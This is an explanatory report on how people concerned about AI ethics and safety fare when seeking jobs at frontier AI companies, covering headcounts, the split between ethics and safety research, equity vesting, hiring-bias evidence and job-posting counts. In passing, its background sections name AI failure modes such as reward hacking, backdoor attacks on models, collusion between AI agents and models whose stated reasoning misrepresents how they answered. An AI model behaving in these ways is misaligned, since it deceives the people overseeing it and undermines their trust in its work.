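# Seeking work at a frontier AI company with ethical concerns about AI: hiring, pay, influence and the choice to stay outside

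## Background: who the applicants are and what the companies hire for

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm). Some of their applicants worry that AI treats some groups unfairly, that it helps criminals, or that people could lose control of it. In this report, an ethics-minded applicant is a job seeker whose record or stated motives show concern about the harms or risks of AI, whatever role they seek. The term covers both a philosopher who wants to shape how a model behaves and a database engineer who once signed an open letter.

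The companies profess much the same concern. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. This means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Some reports suggest that concern about risk can count against applicants, though those who take such language at face value might expect it to count as a qualification.

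### The employers

Until recently these companies were small. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that in late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, up from 85 at the start of that year. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300, nearly eighteen times its late-2023 headcount, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026).

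The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less certain. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, last updated in July 2026, still gave roughly 4,500, which may be the older number carried forward. Woo's chart *Google DeepMind*, which dates from September 2025 at the latest, gave 5,600 staff, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Adding the figures for all three companies, despite their different dates, gives roughly 15,000 people.

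Most of the new jobs are not in ethics or safety. The Financial Times report put OpenAI's hires largely in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some hires also only replace people who left. An August article in Fortune (2026), using data from the firm Zeki, reported that Google DeepMind hired roughly two research and advanced engineering staff for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. At the 2026 rate, about half of the hires replace departing staff.

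### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is work on present harms and values in AI systems, such as bias, privacy and accountability. Companies often call it responsible AI, although some scholars use that phrase for ethics and safety together. AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Outsiders tend to treat the two as one field, but most people who work in them do not, and an applicant from one can seem unfamiliar to people in the other.

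AI safety and AI ethics both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems into practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if machines became far more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into engineering questions, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Roytburg and Miller say ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies come about and whom they serve.

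Suppose, for example, that a lending model turns down too many people from one neighbourhood. A safety researcher would tend to ask whether the designers gave the model the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would tend to ask what history the data reflect, who chose to automate the decision and how a rejected borrower can appeal. Their training roughly matches these questions. Safety researchers mostly trained in machine learning or mathematics. Many ethics researchers are computer scientists too, but they may equally have studied law, sociology or philosophy.

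*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers more often discuss injustice, disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management at work and data collection without consent. The safety papers more often discuss catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoor" attacks on models, collusion between AI agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. Both fields study how to make models explainable, how to test them properly, and how to elicit human values and build them in.

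The professional networks of AI ethics and AI safety barely overlap. Ethics has two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both begun in 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled much of their safety collection from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. New safety work often appears first as a preprint or blog post, and a frontier AI company may publish it. Safety applicants are therefore more likely than ethics applicants to have a record that the people reading the application already follow.

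Two studies measured the separation between the fields, and the broad finding holds despite their limitations. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But they sorted people by keywords, and about half of the people in that network had used terms from both fields, so individuals mix more than the 83.1% figure suggests. They also left out preprints, where much safety work appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers they studied as not engaging substantively with the other field. A language model did the initial sorting, and the two scholars checked every paper it had marked as engaging with the other field but only 100 of the rest, so they may have missed some engagement.

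Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint that engineers make about ethics research, called the scoping argument, that a call for justice or inclusion may be right and still not tell anyone what to change in a model's architecture or training. This may help explain why an employer would welcome safety research but not ethics research. A safety researcher who finds a better way to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous instructions has improved the product, whereas an ethics researcher who concludes that the people affected should have a say in whether the company releases the product has given the company a reason to delay the release.

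The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Ethics researchers developed bias tests and model cards (short documents that set out what a model is for and where it fails), and both fit easily into an engineering process. Some safety researchers think companies should stop training more powerful models, which is advice those companies would find very unwelcome. An employer may mainly distinguish between advice it can build into its work and advice that would hold it back, and each field offers some of both. Neither pair of scholars studied hiring, so this is only a plausible motive.

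### Effective altruism

Accounts of safety hiring often mention effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. It grew largely around Oxford from about 2009, and at first advised people on which charities do the most with each pound they receive. Part of the movement then concluded that preventing human extinction deserves priority, because so many people could live in the future, and AI became a leading worry. Donors close to the movement paid for much of the early safety research. Its members also founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The AI careers listed on the site for the organisation's *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* include technical safety research, governance and policy, security, advocacy and grantmaking, but not AI ethics or compliance. A tie to the movement can bring an applicant contacts but also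 suspicion, particularly since 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in fraud. Many safety researchers have no such tie, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the idea that they all share the movement's long-term philosophy among the field's oversimplified stories.

### Four kinds of work

Technical safety researchers study how models fail and how to prevent those failures. They try to understand a model's internal workings, attack it to expose weaknesses, measure whether it could help someone build a weapon, and develop training methods that make it behave as intended. Their job title is usually research scientist or research engineer, and most of these jobs require strong programming skills.

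Ethics or responsible AI teams work on how products affect the people who use them or are subject to them. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes interviews by Sanna Ali, then a doctoral student in communication at Stanford, with 25 technology workers, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. According to the article, such teams help with problems in training data, apply fairness corrections to finished models and judge whether a model is explicable enough for its intended use. Some companies call them Trust and Safety teams. The interviewees' firms had between 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees, more than any frontier AI start-up at the time, so their experience may not fully apply to such start-ups. Companies have since closed some ethics and safety teams, and in 2026 several hired philosophers.

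People in compliance roles make sure that a company meets legal or formal requirements and document that it does. They work out what a law such as the European Union's AI Act requires of a given model, collect the test results, write the necessary reports and keep a record that a regulator can inspect. Lawyers, auditors and risk managers often do this work. It suits people who care about AI harms but don't want to do research.

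A company's policy team forms its positions on public rules and represents it to governments. The team briefs officials, comments on draft laws and sometimes argues against them. Job titles mislead because companies also use "policy" for staff who write rules for users (what they may ask a model to do) or for the models themselves. An advertisement for a "policy manager" may therefore describe a job influencing legislation or one deciding what a chatbot should refuse.

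Many ethics-minded applicants are software engineers, designers, recruiters or salespeople applying for ordinary jobs rather than any of these four. They may well outnumber the specialists, since companies hire more people for ordinary jobs, but nobody appears to have counted them.

### From posting to offer

Hiring usually starts with a posting, followed by screening, a work test, interviews, reference checks and an offer. The posting describes the role and often gives a salary range. To screen applicants, a recruiter compares each application with the posting, sometimes using software. A referral from a current employee can give an application priority. Applicants who pass may take a work test, a task that resembles the job, such as fixing a faulty training script or writing a two-page memo on a draft law.

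Interviews come next. Some test technical skill, and others let future colleagues judge what the applicant would be like to work with. Some companies add a values interview about the applicant's motives and moral judgement, which Anthropic calls a culture interview. The company then talks to references, normally former managers or collaborators, and makes an offer that sets the level, salary and equity. The order varies, and some employers skip a stage.

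An applicant's views on AI can come up at almost any stage of hiring. A recruiter may see an advocacy group on a CV, an application form may include a question about why the person wants to work on AI, and a referee may mention an old dispute. Companies rarely explain why they reject someone at screening, so the applicant usually cannot tell whether their views played any part.

### How equity vests

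Equity is pay in company shares, and vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own them. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year threshold, called a cliff. Under this schedule, an employee granted 4,800 shares that vest monthly gets nothing if they leave after eleven months. They own 1,200 shares once they complete the twelfth month, and another 100 after each further month until they own the full grant at four years. If they leave after thirty months, they keep 3,000 shares and give up 1,800.

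Many grants are options, which give the employee the right to buy shares later at a price the company sets at the time of the grant. The employee gains only the difference between that price and what the shares are worth. According to Cameron, Anthropic employees held options at an average price of $2.91 when the company sold its shares to the public at $83, a gain of about $80 on each before tax. While a company is private, employees can generally sell only when it arranges or permits a sale, so they may be rich on paper but unable to spend that wealth. Many companies also give former employees about three months to use their vested options or lose them.

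The schedule gives people a reason to stay. It also means that resigning over a matter of principle costs them money, and how much depends on the month they leave.

### A short timeline

The dates below run from the first company principles to the end of 2026. The last entry includes OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside it.

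| Year | Events |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
| 2018 | Google and Microsoft publish AI principles; OpenAI publishes its charter; FAccT and AIES hold their first meetings |
| 2019 | Google sets up an outside ethics council and dissolves it within days |
| 2020 | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, leaves in a dispute over a research paper |
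| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models; Microsoft closes an ethics team; OpenAI starts its Superalignment safety team |
| 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team; current and former AI company staff publish a letter on the right to warn the public; the EU's AI Act enters into force |
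| 2025 | Google drops a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its principles |
| 2026 | AI companies hire philosophers; OpenAI begins embedded assessments; Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange |

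## Judging the claim that ethical commitment counts against an applicant

Ethics-minded applicants who get no offer sometimes suspect that their views were the reason. Other applicants need to know whether this is true, because those who believe it may delete an ethics reading group from their CV or not apply. Public evidence shows fairly well that ethics jobs are scarce. But there is little public evidence for or against the stronger claim that frontier AI companies reject qualified people because of their beliefs, and nobody appears to have run a study that could confirm or refute it.

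### The reports

In July 2025 the business magazine Inc. published an article about AI ethicists who could not find work. The Star newspaper's reprint, *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category*, opens with Lisa Talia Moretti, a UK academic who had been helping conglomerates and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. In October 2024 she found that jobs in her field had all but vanished. The Hustle newsletter's summary of the Inc. article, *There’s no time for ethics in the AI arms race*, adds that many others in the field described few openings, and that companies treated ethics as an afterthought while they rushed out new products.

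Moretti's clients were businesses that use AI, and she was complaining about a whole market rather than any frontier AI company. She was also complaining about a lack of vacancies. A company that treats ethics as an afterthought doesn't advertise jobs for ethicists, so it doesn't have to turn them down.

First-person accounts from named people who say that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind rejected them for their views are hard to find. Rejected applicants have good reason to keep quiet if they may want to apply again, so their silence is weak evidence either way. They may also not know why they were rejected, even after a final interview. One example, unrelated to ethics, is a June 2025 review on Glassdoor (2025), a site where people rate employers. An anonymous candidate described interviewing at OpenAI, hearing several times that they were a "perfect fit", and reaching the final round.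 The recruiter then told them that they lacked the right background. When the candidate asked for feedback, they were told that company policy did not allow it.

No one who hires for a frontier AI company, including recruiters and founders, seems to have said on the record in 2025 or 2026 that they avoid hiring people with known views on safety or ethics, or with ties to effective altruism.

The clearest reports of such ties causing trouble concern a government employer. In 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited anonymous sources who said employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, were outraged at the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. Christiano, a safety researcher who had led a team at OpenAI, got the job, although the employees reportedly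 feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

Two years later Collin Burns lost a post at the same body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Trump administration pushed him out as director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. The Commerce Department, which runs the centre, instead told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that it had decided to move in a different direction and had picked another scientist, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. Even on SAN's version, Burns lost the post because his former employer was then in open conflict with the government. A former Anthropic salesperson with no interest in ethics might have met the same objection.

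Politics could still affect company hiring indirectly. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development. A company that wants government contracts might now prefer staff without public links to effective altruism. Scribner gives no example of a company doing this, and the pressure is too recent to have affected applicants in 2025.

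However, the companies have already hired many people who worry about AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many adherents of effective altruism work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Scribner cites a Time magazine investigation that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists alignment with the company's mission and values among its hiring criteria, and describes a dedication to building safe AI as the one thing its employees share. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* cites an Economist report on the recent demand for people trained in ethics.

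Jacob Coxon may be another counterexample. He helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and quit in September 2026 because he feared that the companies were gambling with human survival. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of people alarmed about AI before either company hired him. Goertzel was attacking Coxon's sincerity, so he had a motive to play up the connection, and the people who hired Coxon may not have known of it. Coxon also had a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would offset many doubts about an applicant for an engineering job.

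These cases rule out a general bar on people who worry about AI, but not a penalty for worrying. A company might employ hundreds of such people and still hold the worry against borderline candidates. It might also welcome concern about human extinction but avoid hiring anyone who has criticised how it collects data.

### Five explanations

At least five things could leave ethics-minded applicants with fewer offers than others, and more than one may apply in a given case.

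Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible tech workforce for All Tech Is Human, which runs a job board in the field. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicist or algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of those jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Growth in other roles could also lower that share, but the whole category would have had to grow about sevenfold for the number of ethics jobs to stay level.

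**Missing technical skills.** Donig found that technical roles in compliance and regulation came to dominate the category over the same period. A philosopher or sociologist who could have filled an ethics post in 2021 may now be a weak candidate, even if they are very good at their own subject, because they lack the programming or auditing experience that employers ask for.

A company with many more good applicants than places turns most of them away whatever they believe. The OpenAI candidate on Glassdoor may have been as suitable as the recruiter said and still lost to somebody slightly better.

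Self-selection can produce differences in who gets hired, because people choose whether and where to apply. Some ethics-minded people refuse on principle to work for a company that trains frontier models. Others may not apply because they expect to be unwelcome. Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, tested a similar deterrent in a large online experiment that simulated a labour market. They assigned participants to be recruiters or candidates for a technical coding task, and the candidates applied with résumés that either showed or hid their gender and age. People who did not fit the stereotype for the task applied at a higher rate when these details were hidden. Expecting bias can therefore keep people from applying, and a rumour that companies reject ethics-minded people could cause some of the shortage that seems to confirm it.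 The effect may be weaker for beliefs than for gender or age, since applicants can leave their beliefs off a résumé.

An employer might reject an applicant because of the views themselves. It might expect the applicant to object to projects, leak documents or resign in public, or it might worry about what customers or officials would think. Or the people doing the hiring might just dislike being around someone who seems to judge them.

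Only the last of these is discrimination against ethical commitment. The table gives an observation that would point to each explanation, but most of the records needed to make these observations belong to the companies.

| Explanation | What one would observe if it were the main cause |
| --- | --- |
| Few ethics jobs | Everyone who applies for ethics roles struggles, including people with no record of activism; ethics-minded engineers do as well as other engineers |
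| Missing technical skills | The gap closes among applicants with equal scores on a work test that graders mark without seeing names or CVs |
| Strong competition | Equally qualified applicants for the same job fail at the same high rate, whatever their views |
| Self-selection | Ethics-minded people are rarer among applicants than among qualified workers, but those who apply for a given job do as well as anyone |
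| Rejection for views | Otherwise identical applications for the same job do worse when they reveal the views |

Some of these observations are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. If recruiters reject ethics-minded applicants at screening, those applicants never take the work test, so comparing the scores of those who do won't reveal the problem. It can also be hard to tell from outside whether someone was rejected for missing skills or for their views, because an interviewer who is uncomfortable with an applicant's opinions can easily say the applicant is "not technical enough".

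### An invented example of a misleading gap

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that some companies hire 0.5% of applicants for policy jobs and 3% of applicants for engineering jobs, and that they treat ethics-minded applicants the same as others for both kinds of job. A thousand ethics-minded people and a thousand others apply. Of the ethics-minded applicants, 900 want policy jobs and 100 want engineering jobs. Among the others, the numbers are reversed.

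| | Ethics-minded applicants | Other applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications for policy jobs | 900 | 100 |
| Expected policy hires, at 0.5% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Applications for engineering jobs | 100 | 900 |
| Expected engineering hires, at 3% | 3 | 27 |
| All expected hires | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Overall hiring rate | 0.75% | 2.75% |

Overall, the other applicants are hired at nearly four times the rate, entirely because of which jobs people chose to apply for. A journalist who saw only the bottom row would see what looked like bias. A US regulator using the common four-fifths screen would also flag the process, because one group's selection rate is only 27% of the other's, and the screen's threshold is 80%.

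The overall hiring rates don't show whether the companies favour or penalise ethics-minded applicants. If the companies favoured them, hiring them at a rate one fifth higher in both kinds of job, these applicants' overall rate would be 0.9%. If the companies hired them at a rate one fifth lower in both, it would be 0.6%. Both figures are far below 2.75%.

Pooling results can also hide unfair treatment. *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, a June 2026 blog post by the recruiter placementist, describes a Stanford paper on pymetrics, a tool that screens applicants with short games. The tool passed the usual test for unequal impact when all the employers' results were combined. When the researchers split the results into 1,746 positions, it worked against Black applicants in about 11% of them.

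The remedy in both cases is to compare people who applied for the same job, but this takes the number of jobs as given. If a company keeps its policy or ethics team small because its leaders don't want to hear objections, the comparison will still show equal treatment. Whether keeping the team small counts as bias against ethics-minded people is partly a matter of definition, but it would leave fewer jobs for them.

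### The audit study that would settle it

In an audit study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one trait and compare the responses. Economists have used this method to measure racial discrimination, for instance by answering newspaper job advertisements in Chicago and Boston with fictitious résumés randomly assigned distinctively white or Black names. No published audit study appears to have tested how employers respond to an applicant who shows a commitment to AI ethics or safety.

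To run such an experiment, researchers would write applications with equivalent degrees, work histories and programming skills, then choose at random which ones carry a signal of ethical commitment. One invented applicant might have been treasurer of a student society for AI ethics, and another treasurer of a student astronomy society. Both need a society because employers may like people who volunteer. The researchers would send out the applications and compare the rates of callbacks (invitations to an interview or to the next stage). Because the signal was assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance would show that employers were reacting to it.

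The choice of signal matters because a line about research on model robustness might help an applicant, while a line about organising protests against AI companies might get the same application rejected. An employer who turned down a member of an effective altruism group might be reacting to presumed party politics, since 70% of the movement's members leaned left in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. A careful study would test several signals, each with its own group of applications.

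The number of applications depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 10% of ordinary applications get a callback and that the signal lowers this to 7%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. The standard approximation for the number of applications per group is

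n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two callback rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.07 the result is about 1,350 applications per group, or 2,700 in all. A study with two kinds of signal and one neutral group would need about 4,050. If callbacks are rarer, as they may well be at companies that attract so many applicants, the requirement grows quickly. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2.1%, which is the same proportional drop, takes about 4,800 per group.

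There are not enough suitable jobs for this. All Tech Is Human's *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* reports 847 postings in one month for work in AI ethics, responsible AI and AI safety, across LinkedIn, Indeed and the organisation's own board. If researchers sent one pair of applications to every posting, they would have 847 per group and about a 60% chance of detecting the fall from 10% to 7%. If they sent only one application to each, to avoid arousing suspicion, the chance would drop to about 35%. Those postings also came from employers of every kind, so a study confined to frontier AI companies would have far fewer.

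Engineering vacancies would allow a larger sample. They would also make a cleaner test, since an engineer's opinions about AI have less to do with the work than a policy adviser's do. But there are very few frontier AI companies. When economists sent out 36,880 résumés of US college seniors in 2016 and 2017, they could use job advertisements from across the business world. Thousands of fictitious engineers applying to three companies would soon attract attention, and the results would reflect the habits of a few recruiters. Invented safety researchers would be even harder to pass off, because the people reading their applications know the field and would look for papers and code that do not exist.

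An audit also stops at the first reply, so it would miss anything that happened in a values interview or a conversation with a referee.

A frontier AI company could run a better test on its own applicants. It could pick a random half of real applications, hide the lines about societies, campaigns and open letters from the recruiters handling them, and compare how ethics-minded people fared in each half. This would require no fictitious candidates and could follow people through to an offer, though their views might still come up in interviews. A less ambitious option is to ask recruiters to rate résumés they know are invented, and to encourage honest answers by matching them with real candidates who fit their stated preferences. That avoids deception, but recruiters who know researchers are watching may hide a preference they are ashamed of.

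### Experiments on people who act on moral grounds

Without an audit study, the closest evidence comes from psychology and accounting. It suggests why people might hold ethical commitment against someone, and lets us guess when they would.

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people respond to someone who refuses on principle to do something they have done themselves. In the first, participants who had made a speech that contradicted their own opinions disliked a person who had refused to make one. Observers who had not been asked to make the speech preferred the refuser to someone who had obeyed.

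That difference between participants and observers matters for hiring. An engineer who interviews candidates at a frontier AI company has already decided that working there is acceptable, and may feel criticized by a candidate who seems to doubt it. An outside recruiter has less at stake. If the finding carries over to hiring, any penalty should be larger when the assessor helps build the models. It should also be larger for a candidate who thinks the company should stop than for one who wants to make its models safer. No one seems to have tested either prediction.

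In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, their term for putting down people who act from moral motives, Minson and Monin (2012) studied what meat eaters thought of a real minority, vegetarians. They asked meat eaters for the words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% offered negative ones. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians either before or after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. Those who imagined being judged first gave lower ratings. Because the researchers controlled the order, this is better evidence than the first study that expecting reproach causes some of the hostility.

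*Do-gooder derogation* (2011), a manuscript version of the paper, gives a reason for studying vegetarians: the refusers in the 2008 studies were made-up individuals, whom a critic could dismiss as a laboratory oddity. Vegetarians are real, but people can express dislike of them in a questionnaire without consequence. A manager who turns down a good engineer out of irritation loses someone they need. More than half of the meat eaters offered no negative words about vegetarians.

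Rank seems to matter too. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) argued that people expect those in authority to object to wrongdoing and expect subordinates to go along with it. They ran three experiments, including one that drew on participants' own experiences at work and one that used an online task involving biased hiring. Objectors came across as less warm than people who complied, but the difference was smaller when the objectors held authority. Those judgements of warmth contributed to social punishment such as insults, pressure and unfriendly behaviour. A job applicant has no authority in the company. On this reasoning, a junior candidate who criticises a company's practices in an interview takes a bigger risk than a prospective head of safety who does the same. However, the experiments dealt with objections to a particular practice, and an applicant who lists an ethics society on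 a CV is not objecting to one.

The experiment closest to hiring concerns whistleblowers. In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2021), accounting professionals assessed a job candidate before and after learning that the candidate had once blown the whistle. The experiment used four versions of the whistleblowing. Participants became less willing to recommend a strong candidate once they knew about it, even though their profession exists partly to catch misreporting.

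Even so, the result supports only a narrow conclusion about ethics-minded applicants. Participants stated an intention but did not hire anyone. They also rated the same person twice, with one new fact in between, which draws more attention to that fact than reading a pile of applications would. And whistleblowing is much stronger evidence of future trouble for an employer than an interest in AI ethics is. Some of the penalty may come from mere association with a dispute. In another hiring experiment, disclosing a workplace investigation that had found no misconduct hurt applicants. The result therefore applies most directly to people who have publicly accused a former AI employer, and much less to someone who wrote a thesis on fairness.

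Moral character can also be a disadvantage after someone is hired. *The dark side of generosity* (Stanley, Neck and Neck, 2023) reports experiments with large samples of full-time managers, which found that managers tend to take unfair advantage of employees with a reputation for generosity. The paper also notes that organisations have reasons to want such employees, who can make an organisation more appealing to customers and recruits. An ethics-minded applicant might therefore be hired easily and then be given more than a fair share of the unrewarded work.

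The law does little to help rejected applicants find out why they were rejected. Eisenstadt and Pacella (2018), in *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, concluded that three out of four US whistleblowing statutes leave people unprotected against the prejudices of future employers. In the UK, only National Health Service employers are specifically banned from discriminating against applicants who appear to be whistleblowers, according to *Job Applicants*, guidance from the whistleblowing charity Protect. Britain's Equality Act 2010 does cover job applicants, and tribunals have accepted that it protects some philosophical beliefs, including ethical veganism. An applicant who wanted the Act to protect a belief about AI would have to persuade a tribunal that the belief qualifies, and would also need evidence that it was the reason for the rejection.

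## Finding the jobs that exist

Most paid work on the harms of AI no longer has "ethicist" in the title. People who search only for ethics jobs will find few, and some of those are compliance jobs or short contracts. The figures most often cited for this come from Deb Donig's tracking of job postings and are easy to misread.

### What Donig's percentages measure

As described above, positions that Donig classes as focused on ethical technology fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. By 2025, technical roles centred on compliance and regulation made up 66% of the field. Donig's ethics group also includes diversity specialists, and many US employers cut diversity jobs in those years for reasons that had little to do with AI, which may explain part of the fall. She adds that the remaining ethics positions are increasingly temporary advisory contracts, with no power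 over how a company builds its systems.

The percentages seem to come from the sample Donig describes in *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series*, which has more than 5,700 job postings, supplemented by interviews with practitioners and critics. Neither article gives the number of postings for each year or the rules for sorting them. Some of her data come from job boards, and All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Careers & Job Board* accepts listings through a submission form. The mix of jobs on such a board depends partly on who submits them, which can change from year to year.

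How jobs are sorted affects the counts because the categories overlap. In *Navigating the Complex Field of Responsible Tech*, Donig divides the field by tradition. Responsible technology is for technical people who build products with human values in mind, public interest technology covers policy and regulation, and ethical technology grew out of philosophy. Her 66% figure counts compliance jobs as technical, but elsewhere she puts them under public interest technology. The comparison of 2021 with 2025 counts algorithmic auditors as ethics staff, but another of her articles counts people who test models for bias as technical staff. A company could have moved a job out of the ethics count just by renaming its auditor an "evaluation engineer".

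Even if every job is classified correctly, the field would have had to grow about sevenfold between 2021 and 2025 to keep the number of ethics jobs level as their share fell from 58% to 8%. That much growth in four years is hard to believe, so the number probably fell, but the shares alone aren't enough to work out by how much. For example, if the field had 1,000 jobs in 2021 and doubled by 2025, ethics jobs would have dropped from 580 to 160.

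### Other counts of postings

Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched job descriptions in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". Almost no AI-related postings contained one in 2019. By March 2025, 0.9% did on average, and 1% did in the United States. The US share was highest in legal jobs, at 3.5%, followed by banking and finance and research and development, both at 2.3%. Technology jobs more often mentioned AI without any of these phrases. Countries with stricter AI laws did not have higher shares, so the researchers suggested that some employers use the language to improve their reputation.

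Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, examined about 4.4 million US postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. They found that the share asking for ethics or governance skills rose from around 6% to around 10% over the period. Total AI postings fell almost to their 2018 level in 2023, but those asking for ethics or governance skills held up better. Demand for these skills was highest in finance and insurance.

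Ten per cent is far more than Indeed's 1%, and the search terms probably explain most of the difference. Wiese and colleagues used 30 keywords for ethics and 58 for governance, drawn up with help from GPT-4 and refined through expert review. An advertisement for a data scientist could count if it required knowledge of privacy law. The researchers say that most of the professionals sought in these advertisements would not have a title like "AI Ethics Manager". Their estimate that US employers seek more than 100,000 such professionals a year is therefore a poor guide to how many dedicated ethics jobs there are.

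These findings are consistent with Donig's, because she measured ethics jobs as a share of a small specialist field, whereas the other researchers measured ethics language as a share of all AI jobs. If a bank stops employing an ethicist and starts asking every data scientist to understand fairness testing, her figure falls and theirs rises. All Tech Is Human's *From Principles to Frameworks to Professionalization* presents the change as good news, describing a field "moving beyond abstract ethics" towards a mature discipline. The change may be good for an auditor, but it does little for someone trained in abstract ethics.

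No independent count of ethics or safety postings seems to cover the period after March 2025. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 331,445 US postings for AI development roles in 2025, or about 27,600 a month. The 847 postings that Donig found in one month would be about 3% of that monthly figure. The comparison is loose, because her 847 include governance jobs that don't involve development, and the same job may have appeared on more than one of the sites she searched.

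### Donig's three types of job

For All Tech Is Human, Donig sorted the work in those 847 postings into types and gave a pay range for each.

| Donig's name for the type | Typical titles | Main work | Pay range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance translator | AI Governance Specialist, Responsible AI Program Manager | Helping technical and legal teams meet rules such as the EU AI Act | $120,000 to $180,000 |
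| Technical guardian | AI Safety Engineer, ML Ethics Researcher | Writing code, testing models for bias, building safeguards | $140,000 to $220,000 or more |
| Ethics theater | Head of Responsible Innovation, AI Ethics Lead | Writing guidelines, attending conferences, dealing with outside critics | $85,000 to $120,000 |

The last label is unfair to some of the jobs it covers, as Donig partly admits. She first describes these jobs as work that engineers can easily ignore, then as a mixed group in which some people give a company real direction. She says a job with one of these titles at Anthropic or the American Civil Liberties Union may be radically different from one with the same title at TikTok or Chevron.

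She suspects a job is for show if the advertisement has it reporting to marketing, communications or human resources, with no clear link to engineers. She is also wary of employers that stress "thought leadership" and outside reputation, mention no budget or team, or boast that the recruit will be their first ethics hire. A first hire has no existing process to rely on and may be laid off first when money is short.

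She is more hopeful when the person would report to product or engineering leaders and when ethics review is already part of product development. She is most hopeful when the company can give an example of a product decision it changed for ethical reasons.

A low salary can also show that a title is inflated. Donig puts entry-level ethics salaries at $85,000 to $110,000 and senior leadership salaries at $180,000 to $250,000 or higher, so a "Head of Responsible Innovation" on $95,000 would be earning entry-level pay.

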